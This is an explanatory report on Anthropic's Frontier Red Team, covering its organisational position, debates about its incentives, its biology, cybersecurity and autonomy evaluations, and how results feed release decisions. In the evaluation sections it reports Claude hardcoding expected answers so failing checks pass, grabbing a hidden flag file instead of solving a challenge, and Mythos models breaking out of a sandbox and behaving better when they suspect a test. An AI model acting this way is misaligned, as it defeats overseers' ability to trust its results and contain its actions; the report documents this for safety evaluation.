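The Frontier Red Team belongs to the Anthropic Institute, a research unit that the company formed in March 2026 under its co-founder Jack Clark. The team was previously part of the policy division, which Clark also ran. His role in both departments matters in the argument over whether the team's public warnings also help Anthropic achieve its policy goals in Washington.

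### In the policy division

In September 2025, the Frontier Red Team answered to the executive in charge of dealing with governments, although it did technical work. Anthropic's other safety and security teams, including Safeguards, answered to the company's technical leadership, Goldman reported.

Clark told Goldman that this was a "very intentional decision". He wanted the team's evidence to guide both the company's choices and the public debate. Policy staff deal with officials and legislators, so they can easily pass on test findings. Clark had led policy at OpenAI, and The Verge reported that he was Anthropic's head of public policy for more than five years.

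The arrangement also partly separated the testers from the people who build the models. Managers who want to release a model on time have a reason to dislike a worrying test result, but they have less power to discourage testers who report to someone else. The head of a policy division may instead be tempted to favor alarming results, because these help a company that is asking for regulation. Testers outside the technical departments also depend on those departments for early access to new models and for engineers who know how the models work.

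### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also test their models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's red teaming informs its Preparedness Framework, which, like the RSP, ties protections to levels of capability. Goldman reported that the red teams at both companies sat closer to technical security and research than Anthropic's did.

Her comparison describes September 2025. Anthropic reorganised six months later, and either of the others may have reorganised since, so the comparison is weak evidence of where their testers sit now.

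Reporting lines may also matter less than how managers treat what safety staff tell them. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in October 2026. In a resignation essay quoted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Robinson wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the remedy had to go beyond new rules or laws and change their culture. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's safety culture was stronger than OpenAI's but still inadequate. Robinson is only one former employee, but his job was close to the technical work and he still wasn't satisfied that OpenAI was acting on what it knew.

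### The move to the Anthropic Institute

On 11 March 2026, Anthropic announced that the Institute would combine and expand three research teams: the Frontier Red Team; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI; and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. Clark gave up the policy job and became Head of Public Benefit.

Public Policy became a separate organisation under Sarah Heck, who had been Anthropic's Head of External Affairs and had earlier worked at the White House National Security Council. Her staff promote the company's positions on issues like model safety, export controls and who pays for the electricity that AI uses. The policy team had tripled during 2025, according to The Verge, and Anthropic was about to open its first office in Washington.

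The Institute had around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact*. The Frontier Red Team had about 15 researchers in September 2025, so it probably supplied about half the staff.

The move gave the team economists and social scientists as close colleagues. A hacking specialist can show that a model finds flaws in hospital software, for example, but an economist can better estimate what an attack would cost and who would pay to prevent it. The founding hires Anthropic named all joined this side of the Institute. Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, came to lead work on AI and the rule of law, and Anton Korinek and Zoë Hitzig came to work on economics. The Institute was also starting to forecast AI progress, which the red team's sub-teams already did for their own subjects.

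Anthropic made the change during a dispute with the US government. Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* (2026) reports that the government had recently suspended the use of Anthropic's tools in its institutions, and that the company was suing over its designation as a supply chain risk. Anthropic did not mention the dispute in its announcement, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the dispute led to the change.

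The company also left out much of what an outsider would need to judge the team's independence. It did not say whether Graham reports directly to Clark, how large the team's budget is, or who can delay or edit its findings. It also did not say whether the team can formally object to a release, or whether the technical departments must give it each new model by a set date. Access matters as much as the right to object, because a department that controls access can slow the testing without disputing a result.

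The arrangement appears to have lasted. In November 2026, Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* still described Clark as head of the Institute. A larger reshuffle at the end of that month mostly concerned other departments. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, over six times the red team's last known size, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier.

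### Threats and resilience

In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda for the Institute with four areas: economic diffusion, threats and resilience, AI systems in the wild, and AI-driven R&D. It said that many of the questions under "threats and resilience" would drive the Frontier Red Team's research. They include:

- **Attack and defence:** whether AI gives attackers a lasting advantage in cybersecurity and biology.
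- **Speed:** whether defences such as automatic software repair can keep up, given that AI improves in months while regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators take years to respond.
- **The price of risk:** whether markets can get people to prepare for a predictable threat before it arrives.
- **Crises:** what AI would need in place of the Cold War hotline between Washington and the Kremlin, perhaps with companies on one or both ends of the line.
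- **Surveillance:** whether AI makes it cheaper or more effective, and whether anyone can detect when a useful tool is serving repression.

The team can answer only part of such questions by evaluating Claude. Suppose a test shows that a model can turn a newly announced software flaw into a working attack in one day. If hospitals install the repair within 12 hours, the attack comes too late, but if they take 30 days, the attacker has 29 days to use it. The model's score is the same in both cases, so the team also has to study the defenders.

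The agenda is less clear about the team's older work. Autonomy was one of its three original subjects, but Anthropic named no team for AI-driven R&D, the area that covers the Institute's questions about AI systems that help build their successors. This area includes measuring the speed of AI research and running a "fire drill" for a sudden acceleration. The Frontier Red Team probably contributes, since its web page lists autonomous systems among its subjects. The agenda also doesn't mention the RSP, so it is unclear how the team divides its time between these broad questions and the tests that a new model needs before release.

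Anthropic said the Institute would shape the company's decisions, and gave the example of cyber threat analyses that feed into Project Glasswing, one of its cybersecurity initiatives. It also expected the Institute's work to become important input for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects a majority of Anthropic's board. The red team's findings could therefore reach people above the company's managers. But Anthropic did not say that the team could take a concern to the trust if Clark or Amodei disagreed with it.

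### The argument about incentives

Jen Weedon, a Columbia University lecturer who researches red teaming, told Goldman in 2025 that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. She said that Anthropic, by putting the team under policy, was treating catastrophic risks as political, reputational and regulatory problems as well as technical ones. She thought this showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy", and that it probably gave the company leverage in Washington.

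Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department official who later worked in defence technology, saw a business advantage in much the same thing. She said companies that build their strategy on safety and openness earn the trust of regulators and "help shape the rules", and that this trust determines who gets the most valuable and sensitive work. Anthropic had also sought that trust by setting up an advisory council on national security in July 2025, which included former senators, senior defence officials and nuclear experts.

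Clark told Goldman that he expected the team's work to lead eventually to "a far larger market for AI systems than exists today", but said that its main purpose was to learn about safety. A year later, Anthropic wrote in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that activities such as safety research have both public benefit and "for-profit value, so we house them directly in the company".

Nobody outside the company can measure which motive is stronger, and the two often lead to the same action. Outsiders can tell them apart only when an honest finding would hurt the company.

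#### Did the move answer Weedon?

The 2026 move partly addresses Weedon's objection. The executive who oversees the testers no longer runs the company's lobbying, so he has less reason to want results that support its current arguments in Congress. The team now sits alongside researchers, and the Institute promised to report "candidly" on what it learned.

The rest of the objection stands, because Anthropic can use a finding in Washington whichever department produced it. On the team's own page, under the heading "Bridging research and policy", Anthropic still says that its researchers turn technical findings into evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry. Graham was also still making the political case himself in July 2026, four months after the move, when he called for industry-wide standards and warned that models could hack systems, blackmail users and attempt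 to improve themselves, Revell reported. A team that finds a danger has good reason to tell officials, but doing so also supports the company's position.

The evidence for Weedon's point about leverage is mixed. Any influence the team gave Anthropic did not prevent the government from cutting off the company's tools in early 2026. But later that year, federal policymakers wanted to know what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill, according to Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team.

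The team's report on Claude's break-ins at three organisations is better evidence of its independence, because it was embarrassing for a company that markets itself on safety. But Anthropic published it nine days after OpenAI had admitted to a similar incident. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic's review and probably made Anthropic's own admission less damaging.

The company's letter to Congress about the incidents was more defensive. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that Anthropic had written that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, rather than as evidence that the models had bad goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The episode suggests that separating research from lobbying can help, since the public could compare the testers' detailed account with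 what the company told legislators.

#### Regulatory capture

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, made the harsher charge of regulatory capture. He claimed that Amodei frightens lawmakers into passing rules that help Anthropic and hurt its rivals, and that he wants to "control the entire industry". Amodei called this "an outrageous lie".

Huang has his own interest, since Anthropic supports export controls on the advanced chips that Nvidia sells. Still, the charge is plausible in principle, because mandatory testing costs a large company a smaller share of its revenue than it costs a small one, and Anthropic already has a team to do it.

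In autumn 2026, Calvin and other critics objected that Anthropic's draft federal bill was too weak. It would have overridden significant parts of state law, and they thought it made blocking a dangerous model too hard for the government. If they are right, the dispute suggests the danger is that Anthropic writes lenient rules for itself, rather than strict ones that only it can meet.

Cimino replied that Congress should override state law only in return for a very strong federal standard. He said the bill was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous abilities and insufficient safeguards, and he promised to revise the wording on state law. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft fell well short of the standard Cimino described.

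Even if Huang is right about Amodei's motives, the red team's results could be correct, and outsiders with access to the models could repeat the tests. Such motives, like the staff's optimism about AI progress, would be more likely to bias the choice of tests than the results.

#### Lin's test

Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Goldman that the test of Anthropic's seriousness was whether it would put legitimate national-security concerns raised by its own policy team ahead of its business. He said the answer would depend on who was in charge at the time, and that the leaders might be different in two years.

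In his dispute with Calvin, Amodei listed choices he considered costly, including delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Defense Department. Mowshowitz agreed that these had cost Anthropic a good deal, but thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a further delay: Anthropic would start pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model in January instead of November so that it could improve its safety and security first. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would cost the company revenue sooner than a delay to pre-training. Mathur reported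 that Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

The delay is evidence in Anthropic's favour, especially since the company's stock-market filing a month earlier had told investors, as thezvi read it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that it would not slow down alone. But Lin asked what would happen when the company's own testers raised a concern that its leaders would rather not hear, and the delay doesn't quite answer that. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and he did not attribute it to a finding by the red team.

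Anthropic's leaders, at least, are likely to stay the same. The stock-market filing gives the company's seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on certain matters, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

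Clark, who heads the red team's unit, is one of Anthropic's seven founders. That gives him unusual power to defend the team, but he also has an unusual amount to lose if its findings damage the company. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) estimated his wealth at $23.3 billion after Anthropic's shares began trading. He has pledged 80 percent of his equity to charity, which would leave him with about $4.7 billion if nearly all his wealth is in Anthropic shares. The pledge is revocable, and the charities would also receive less if the share price fell.

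## What does the team measure in biology, cybersecurity and autonomy?

The team measures how close Claude comes to enabling three outcomes: a novice making a biological weapon, unskilled criminals carrying out serious cyberattacks, and AI research speeding up until people lose track of the risks. In early 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude had not reached the danger threshold in biology or autonomy, and was unsure how much harm its hacking abilities could do. By late 2026, Anthropic was treating its best models as able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and several of the early tests had become too easy to be useful.

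Anthropic published the early results in the system card (the report a company issues with a new model) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in the team's March 2025 progress report. Later system cards cover the same subjects, but the team may not have done all the work behind them, since Anthropic may have moved some of the biology to Safeguards.

The team designed many of the early tests to rule out danger. It chose tasks easier than causing real harm and set a pass mark in advance. A model that failed was unlikely to be able to cause the harm, but the team needed a harder test to find out whether a model that passed could.

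### What Claude knew about biology

In early 2025, the team's main fear was that Claude would significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a biological weapon. Anthropic later said it put biology first because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and because some material obstacles have shrunk as synthetic DNA has become cheaper and laboratory equipment easier to buy. The team ran no tests of its own on chemical weapons and left testing on nuclear weapons to the US government.

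The most direct test of knowledge was a set of 33 questions about biological weapons. In summer 2024, people with general science degrees, degrees in the field and doctorates in the field answered them as three separate groups. To pass, a model had to match or beat the doctorate holders on 27 questions. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat them on 17, about as many as the model before it. Outside experts marked the answers by hand, so small differences between models mean little.

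Claude did better on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions cover problems that virologists meet in the laboratory, and often include a picture. Each question lists several statements, and a model must pick all the true ones and no false ones, so a random answer to a question with five statements would be right only once in 32 (2⁵) tries.

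Within a year, Claude went from scoring below expert virologists on this test to scoring comfortably above them. The comparison was demanding because the experts answered questions in their own specialities. Few of them did well outside those specialities, so a model that matched them across the whole test would have a wider range of expertise than any one of them.

The team also used four tasks from LabBench, a public multiple-choice test of laboratory skills made by the research organisation FutureHouse. The pass mark was human level on all four. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude was better than human experts at planning how to clone DNA, close to them at understanding laboratory protocols and editing genetic sequences, and worse at reading scientific figures.

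Claude had therefore not passed LabBench under the team's own rule. Anthropic still called the test saturated, meaning scores had risen too high to be informative, and stopped using it to rule out danger. This was the cautious choice because the team had tested Claude without a search engine or biology software, which a real user could add.

In a longer test, Claude had to use software tools to work through 13 linked tasks that imitate the process of acquiring a dangerous virus. SecureBio and the consulting firm Deloitte helped design the tasks. The team would have ruled the danger out if Claude had scored below 50 percent, and treated it as present if the score had been above 80 percent. Claude scored 69.7 percent, so the result was unclear.

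None of these tests involved a novice, and an expert-level answer is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't carry out the instructions. Anthropic said it did not know how much hands-on skill matters compared with knowledge, and that the experts it consulted disagreed about this.

### The controlled trials of early 2025

To find out what people could do with Claude, Anthropic ran controlled trials with its own employees and outsiders from Sepal AI. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet. Others also had Claude, in most cases a preview of 3.7 Sonnet. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

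| Participants | Average score, internet only | Average score with Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal AI | 24% | 50% | 2.1 |
| Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 80 percent with Claude would indicate a dangerous model. It had also estimated that the risk would stay acceptable if a model multiplied people's performance in a realistic trial by no more than 2.8, and would rise significantly at 5. Both groups were well below 2.8.

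The limit of 5 was of no practical use in these trials because the ratio could not reach it. The maximum score was 100 percent, so with an internet-only average of 24 percent, the highest possible ratio was 100 / 24 = 4.2. The lower limit of 2.8 could still serve as a warning. To exceed it, the Sepal group would have needed an average of about 67 percent with Claude, and the employees about 76 percent.

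One Anthropic employee's plan scored 91 percent, but even that plan would have failed in reality. This is probably because the marking gave credit for separate steps, so a plan could earn most of the marks and still get wrong one essential step that made the rest worthless. Anthropic did not describe the mistakes. Doing so would have told an attacker what to correct.

Deloitte's specialists reached a similar conclusion after questioning Claude for three days. They found that it was sometimes more accurate than the previous model but still made errors that would have stopped a real attempt.

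A controlled trial alarmed the team in February 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was probably one of these trials, since they tested previews of that model and are the only ones of their kind in its system card. But Anthropic did not date them or mention any alarm in the card or the progress report. It is also unclear whether the employees or the Sepal group produced the worrying result.

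The trials are good evidence that Claude improved written plans, but weak evidence of how much. Scores varied widely among people who used Claude, and some employees used the public version of an older model, which may have refused to answer some questions. Anthropic's staff are also unusually practised at using Claude. Above all, nobody had to obtain materials, work in a laboratory or keep a project going for months.

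### From novices to experts

Anthropic repeated the planning trial with the Claude 4 models. People with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports groups of 8 to 10 people, so one or two talented participants could noticeably change a group's average. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, found no comparable trial at the other six companies it reviewed, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

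The team had also run a small study in a real laboratory in 2024. Eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and Claude made no visible difference. But everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to help. Anthropic took this as a sign that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many experts think. The study was too small and its tasks too basic to establish that. In September 2025 the company was co-sponsoring a larger study of harder laboratory work.

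By 2026, Anthropic had largely stopped asking whether Claude could help a novice make a weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, the company treated the model as having reached the first of its policy's two weapons thresholds, "CB-1" (helping a novice make a known weapon). It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the second, "CB-2" (standing in for rare experts).

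Anthropic's models have become much more capable at scientific work in about a year. In September 2026, Anthropic said that models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. It said its newer models could handle far more complex scientific work.

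The newest test, from November 2026, gave specialists a difficult research task and 16 hours. One task involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare-earth elements; both were presumably harmless substitutes for weapons research. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 from its system card:

- Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.
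- Of the 16 participants in each task, 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished in time without it.
- No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that Claude made the specialists 7.5 times as fast. But much of what they produced was impractical. Claude overestimated how new its ideas were and cited studies that were only loosely relevant. The estimates of time saved are also opinions, whereas the 2025 planning trials compared the scores of people with and without a model.

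Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have counted as reaching it. He also doubted that this kind of exercise would give advance warning of a sudden jump. In the 2025 trials, Anthropic had at least named a score beforehand. Without one, evaluators can easily judge each new model only slightly more dangerous than the last and keep raising the threshold.

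### Hacking puzzles

In cybersecurity, the team feared that Claude would let people with little skill launch many more attacks, or more destructive ones. In early 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether the extra damage would be catastrophic.

The easiest test was Intercode, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges made for high-school competitions. Claude solved less than a quarter of them at first and nearly all of them less than a year later. The team compared this to a high-school student reaching undergraduate level, and called 2024 a "zero to one" moment for AI in cybersecurity. By March 2025, Intercode was too easy for Claude to measure further progress.

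Claude's score on Cybench, a harder set of challenges drawn from four competitions, rose from about 5 percent to about a third in a year, still leaving room for improvement. The system card uses a more generous count, in which one success in repeated attempts is enough. By that count, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of the 34 challenges tested and its immediate predecessor solved 14. Most of the year's gain in the number of challenges Claude could solve at all therefore came before 3.7 Sonnet, which may have solved the same problems more reliably.

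Anthropic relied more on challenges that outside specialists had built for it than on Cybench, which was not the basis for its safety judgement. The challenges were graded by how long they would take a person. Claude solved 13 of 23 easy ones (under three hours) and 4 of 13 medium ones (three to five hours), mostly with up to 30 attempts at each. The previous model had solved 11 easy and 2 medium ones.

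Claude solved seven of the eight website challenges, but none of the four that required it to find its own way through several connected machines. It also failed all four that required working out what a program does without its source code. Anthropic cared most about the challenges with connected machines because they were closest to a real attack. Anthropic did not run its hardest challenges because Claude had struggled with the medium ones.

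The team reads some of the transcripts to check how Claude got its answers. In one challenge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not make its attack work, so it searched the computer and found the hidden string in a file. The automatic scoring counted this as a success, although Claude hadn't shown the skill the challenge was meant to test. It did show an ability to find shortcuts, which can also be dangerous.

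### Networks of 50 machines

The team worked with Carnegie Mellon University to test Claude on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. To succeed, Claude had to explore the network, move from machine to machine and take all of the specified data.

Claude could not take all the data from the simulated networks on its own. The researchers then gave it Incalmo, a set of tools that turns simple instructions into detailed technical steps. With these tools and five attempts per network, Claude took all the data at least once from two of the three networks. One simulation resembled a well-known theft of personal records from a credit reporting agency.

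The result shows that ordinary software can supply the missing part of an attack without a better model. An attacker might build similar tools, so testing a model alone can make it seem safer than it is. But the success was partly due to Incalmo's developers, and their tools did not yet work outside these simulations. Anthropic called the result a foreshadowing rather than a sign of immediate harm, and expected models to improve until they no longer needed such help.

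That summer, the team and an outside firm, Pattern Labs, tested the Claude 4 models on tasks ranging from single puzzles to simulated networks. They reported in Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) that Claude Opus 4 was markedly better at changing its approach when something failed, whereas earlier models had kept repeating the same mistake.

### Competitions against people

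Anthropic (2025) also entered Claude in seven hacking competitions designed mainly for people. The challenges were new, so Claude could not have seen the answers in training, and its results could be compared with those of the human teams.

| Competition | Type | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Collegiate Cyber Defense, qualifier (February) | Defending a network | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF (March) | Puzzles, mainly for high schools | 297th of 10,460; solved 32 of 41 |
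| Hack The Box AI vs Human (March) | Puzzles | 30th of 161; solved 19 of 20 |
| Collegiate Cyber Defense, regional (March) | Defending a network | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF (April) | Expert puzzles | Solved none |
| DEF CON qualifier (April) | Expert puzzles | Solved none |
| Airbnb (June) | Puzzles, for invited technology companies | 39th of about 180; solved 15 of 30 |

Anthropic said that Claude "often" finished in the top quarter, which it did in three of the seven competitions. Its top 3 percent finish in PicoCTF is also less impressive than it looks, because 3,927 of the teams solved nothing. Among the 6,533 that solved at least one challenge, Claude finished in the top 5 percent. Claude solved nothing in PlaidCTF, but so did about 70 percent of the teams there.

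Claude's main advantage was speed. In the Airbnb contest, it solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, then solved only two more in the next two days. In the Hack The Box contest, it started 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment. It worked through the challenges while he moved, and kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes after it started.

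Claude was weaker over long periods. In a defence contest, one server played an aquarium animation made of text characters whenever someone logged in. A person would have ignored the animation, but its characters filled Claude's working memory until it lost track of its task.

The two defence results are the least reliable. In the qualifier, the attackers attacked Claude less aggressively than they attacked the human teams, and in the regional contest Claude did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras. Both differences made its task easier, but the researchers had also given it an outdated tool in the qualifier, which held it back. Nobody can say whether the advantages or the handicap had the larger effect.

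### Real software instead of puzzles

By 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude's ability to find flaws in software that people use. The tests in the Mythos 5.1 system card include one based on the Firefox 147 browser and another, OSS-Fuzz, named after a project that checks open-source programs for faults.

In another test, a model looks for flaws that people have already found and published. Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 such flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 percent with its safeguards off, or about 150 fewer flaws. The two models were released less than two months apart. This test may also soon be too easy, since the higher score is already nearly 90 percent.

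The figures can't be compared with the 2025 Cybench scores because the tasks are different. Published flaws may also have been in the training text, so new discoveries are better evidence. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said the model had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scans for flaws. Mozilla had worked closely with Anthropic all year, so he was well informed but not independent.

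Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it saw no sign that the model could develop new kinds of offensive capability. But the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 showed that Claude had progressed beyond the simulated networks of 2025.

### Can Claude do AI research?

On autonomy, the team feared that AI models would speed up AI research so much that people could no longer track or control the resulting risks. In early 2025, the threshold for danger was a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or otherwise dramatically speed up the development of more powerful models.

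The main autonomy test, in use since 2024, was whether a model could complete programming tasks that take an entry-level developer two to eight hours. Anthropic reasoned that a model that couldn't do a wide range of such tasks couldn't replace a researcher either. As a stand-in for these tasks, it used 42 real bug reports that would take a person more than an hour to fix, drawn from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. A model had to fix half of them to pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed an average of 9.65, or 23 percent.

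Claude came closer to passing a test from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models handle long tasks. Claude had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. The score falls if the program misses duplicates or deletes entries it should keep. Claude's median score was 70.2 percent, barely above the roughly 67 percent for a program that returns the file unchanged. To pass, Claude needed to reach 80 percent in at least six of its 30 attempts, and it did so in four.

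Anthropic also wrote seven machine-learning research problems in which Claude had to improve existing code. In the published results, Claude was far below human level on a task about controlling movement. Another task was to speed up a program for training AI models. An expert had made the program about four times as fast, and Claude made it seven times as fast in one run.

Claude then kept changing the program until some of the checks on its calculations failed. It wrote the expected answers directly into the code so that the checks would pass, instead of going back to the version that worked. By the end, the program ran worse than at the start. The run showed engineering skill but poor judgement about when to stop, and judgement is a large part of research.

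On a selection of METR's research-engineering problems, Claude averaged 0.24 on a scale where 0 was the solution it started from and 1 was an expert's. Together, these results were good evidence that Claude could not replace a researcher in early 2025. Higher scores would have been harder to interpret. Anthropic acknowledged that a model could do well on such problems without greatly accelerating research, since the tests don't measure whether it can choose what to study or persuade colleagues that the work matters.

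### Has AI research doubled in speed?

Tasks of two to eight hours became too short to show the limits of what Claude could do. CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, directed more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system. Anthropic chose to publicise this demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such projects fail. But a model that can complete one even occasionally needs longer tests than bug fixes that take an afternoon.

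Anthropic also checks how models behave when they are free to act. In 2026, it put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Part of this drop may be because models behave better when they suspect a test, a suspicion Mythos 5.2 voiced more often than earlier models did. Anthropic thinks these suspicions make real-world behaviour harder to predict, Help Net Security reported.

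Anthropic now tries to measure AI's effect on AI research directly, by estimating how much AI speeds up its own work. It changed its threshold for automated research in August 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). A month later, it said that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and engineers, and that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI.

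In November, METR estimated that AI research inside Anthropic had accelerated by a factor of about 1.9, close to that threshold, and possibly by as much as 3. A year's research takes 6.3 months at 1.9 times the speed, compared with six months at 2 times. Mowshowitz argued that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not confidently say that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold.

Anthropic has a partial defence, because METR's figure was for a different internal model and had a central value below 2. But Mowshowitz considered the two models reasonably close in ability, and no one can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.9 from 2. The answer therefore depends on the burden of proof. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold at a pace that has "plausibly" doubled, and an estimate that runs up to 3 makes a doubling plausible. If Anthropic instead waits for its own measures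 to show a sustained doubling, it could pass the threshold some time before it realises it has.

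## How do its tests affect the release of a model?

The Frontier Red Team supplies evidence about a new model and recommends a level of protection, but it doesn't decide whether Anthropic releases the model. Since October 2024, that decision has belonged to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the RSP. The team's results have delayed one release by ten days and led Anthropic to put stronger protections on another.

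### From test to decision

The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published in February 2025, describes the usual steps. The red team tests the model and summarises its findings in a report, which the Alignment Stress-Testing team independently reviews and criticises. Both teams' work then goes to the chief executive and the RSO, who determine which ASL applies.

The second team provides a useful check because the red team chooses its own tests. A critic can ask, for example, whether Claude failed a task because it lacked the skill or because the testers didn't try hard enough to draw the skill out. But both teams work for Anthropic, and so do the people who rule on their arguments, including Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, who became RSO in October 2024.

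The roles have changed with the policy:

| Version of the RSP | What the tests are for | Chief executive and RSO | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Checking the model against marks set in advance | RSO oversees the policy | Board approves the tests in advance |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Showing that the model is far enough from the thresholds | Decide | Learn of the decision before the company goes ahead |
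| 2.2, May 2025 | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Supporting an overall assessment of risk | Decide | Learn of the decision promptly afterwards; must approve it in one special case |

Anthropic explains the first of these changes in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them in advance had become impractical. Fixed tests could also miss new dangers or be too cautious. From October 2024, the company therefore had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, using the best evidence available at the time.

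That gave the red team more influence and made its work harder to check. When the test and pass mark are fixed, a director needs only the score to know whether a model has passed, but when the testers present an argument, the director also has to judge whether they chose the right evidence. Anthropic added internal criticism and advice from outside experts in the same revision, which partly makes up for this.

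The company also loosened its testing rules. It now had to run a full assessment when a model's effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or when six months of later improvements had built up. The six-month interval had previously been three months, which Anthropic found forced teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The company also dropped a rule about using 1 percent of compute to draw out a model's abilities, and another requiring a sixfold safety buffer. It admitted that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

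A tester who thinks Anthropic is breaking the policy can report it anonymously, and at least one executive who receives such reports must not answer to the RSO. The board gets a summary every quarter. Reporting helps less when a tester thinks Amodei and the RSO have weighed the evidence badly, because the policy leaves that judgment to them.

### The October 2024 round

The Wall Street Journal described one full round of tests in its December 2024 article on the team. The model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October.

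The team had been preparing for months, partly by finding out how well people do on the same tests. It then launched thousands of tests. Newton Cheng, who ran the cybersecurity tests, started a thousand copies of Claude from his laptop and told each one to break into a simulated computer or website and steal data.

Results came in for nearly two weeks. The team concluded that the model was still far enough from the thresholds and recommended ASL-2, the protections Anthropic already had in place. Staff had a last chance to raise doubts, and Anthropic released the model the next day.

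Version 2.0 of the RSP took effect on 15 October, a week before the release, so the team must have started testing under the old rules and made its recommendation under the new ones. The change probably made little difference, because Anthropic judged the model to be short of every threshold, but it would have mattered if the scores had been close to a threshold that the new version abolished.

One day is also very little time to address a serious objection. By then a company has usually prepared its announcement and briefed its customers, so an employee with a vague worry would have found it hard to speak up. The schedule suggests that Anthropic expected a favourable answer. Four months later, the team got a result that it couldn't interpret in time, and Anthropic moved the launch date.

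### Ten days in February 2025

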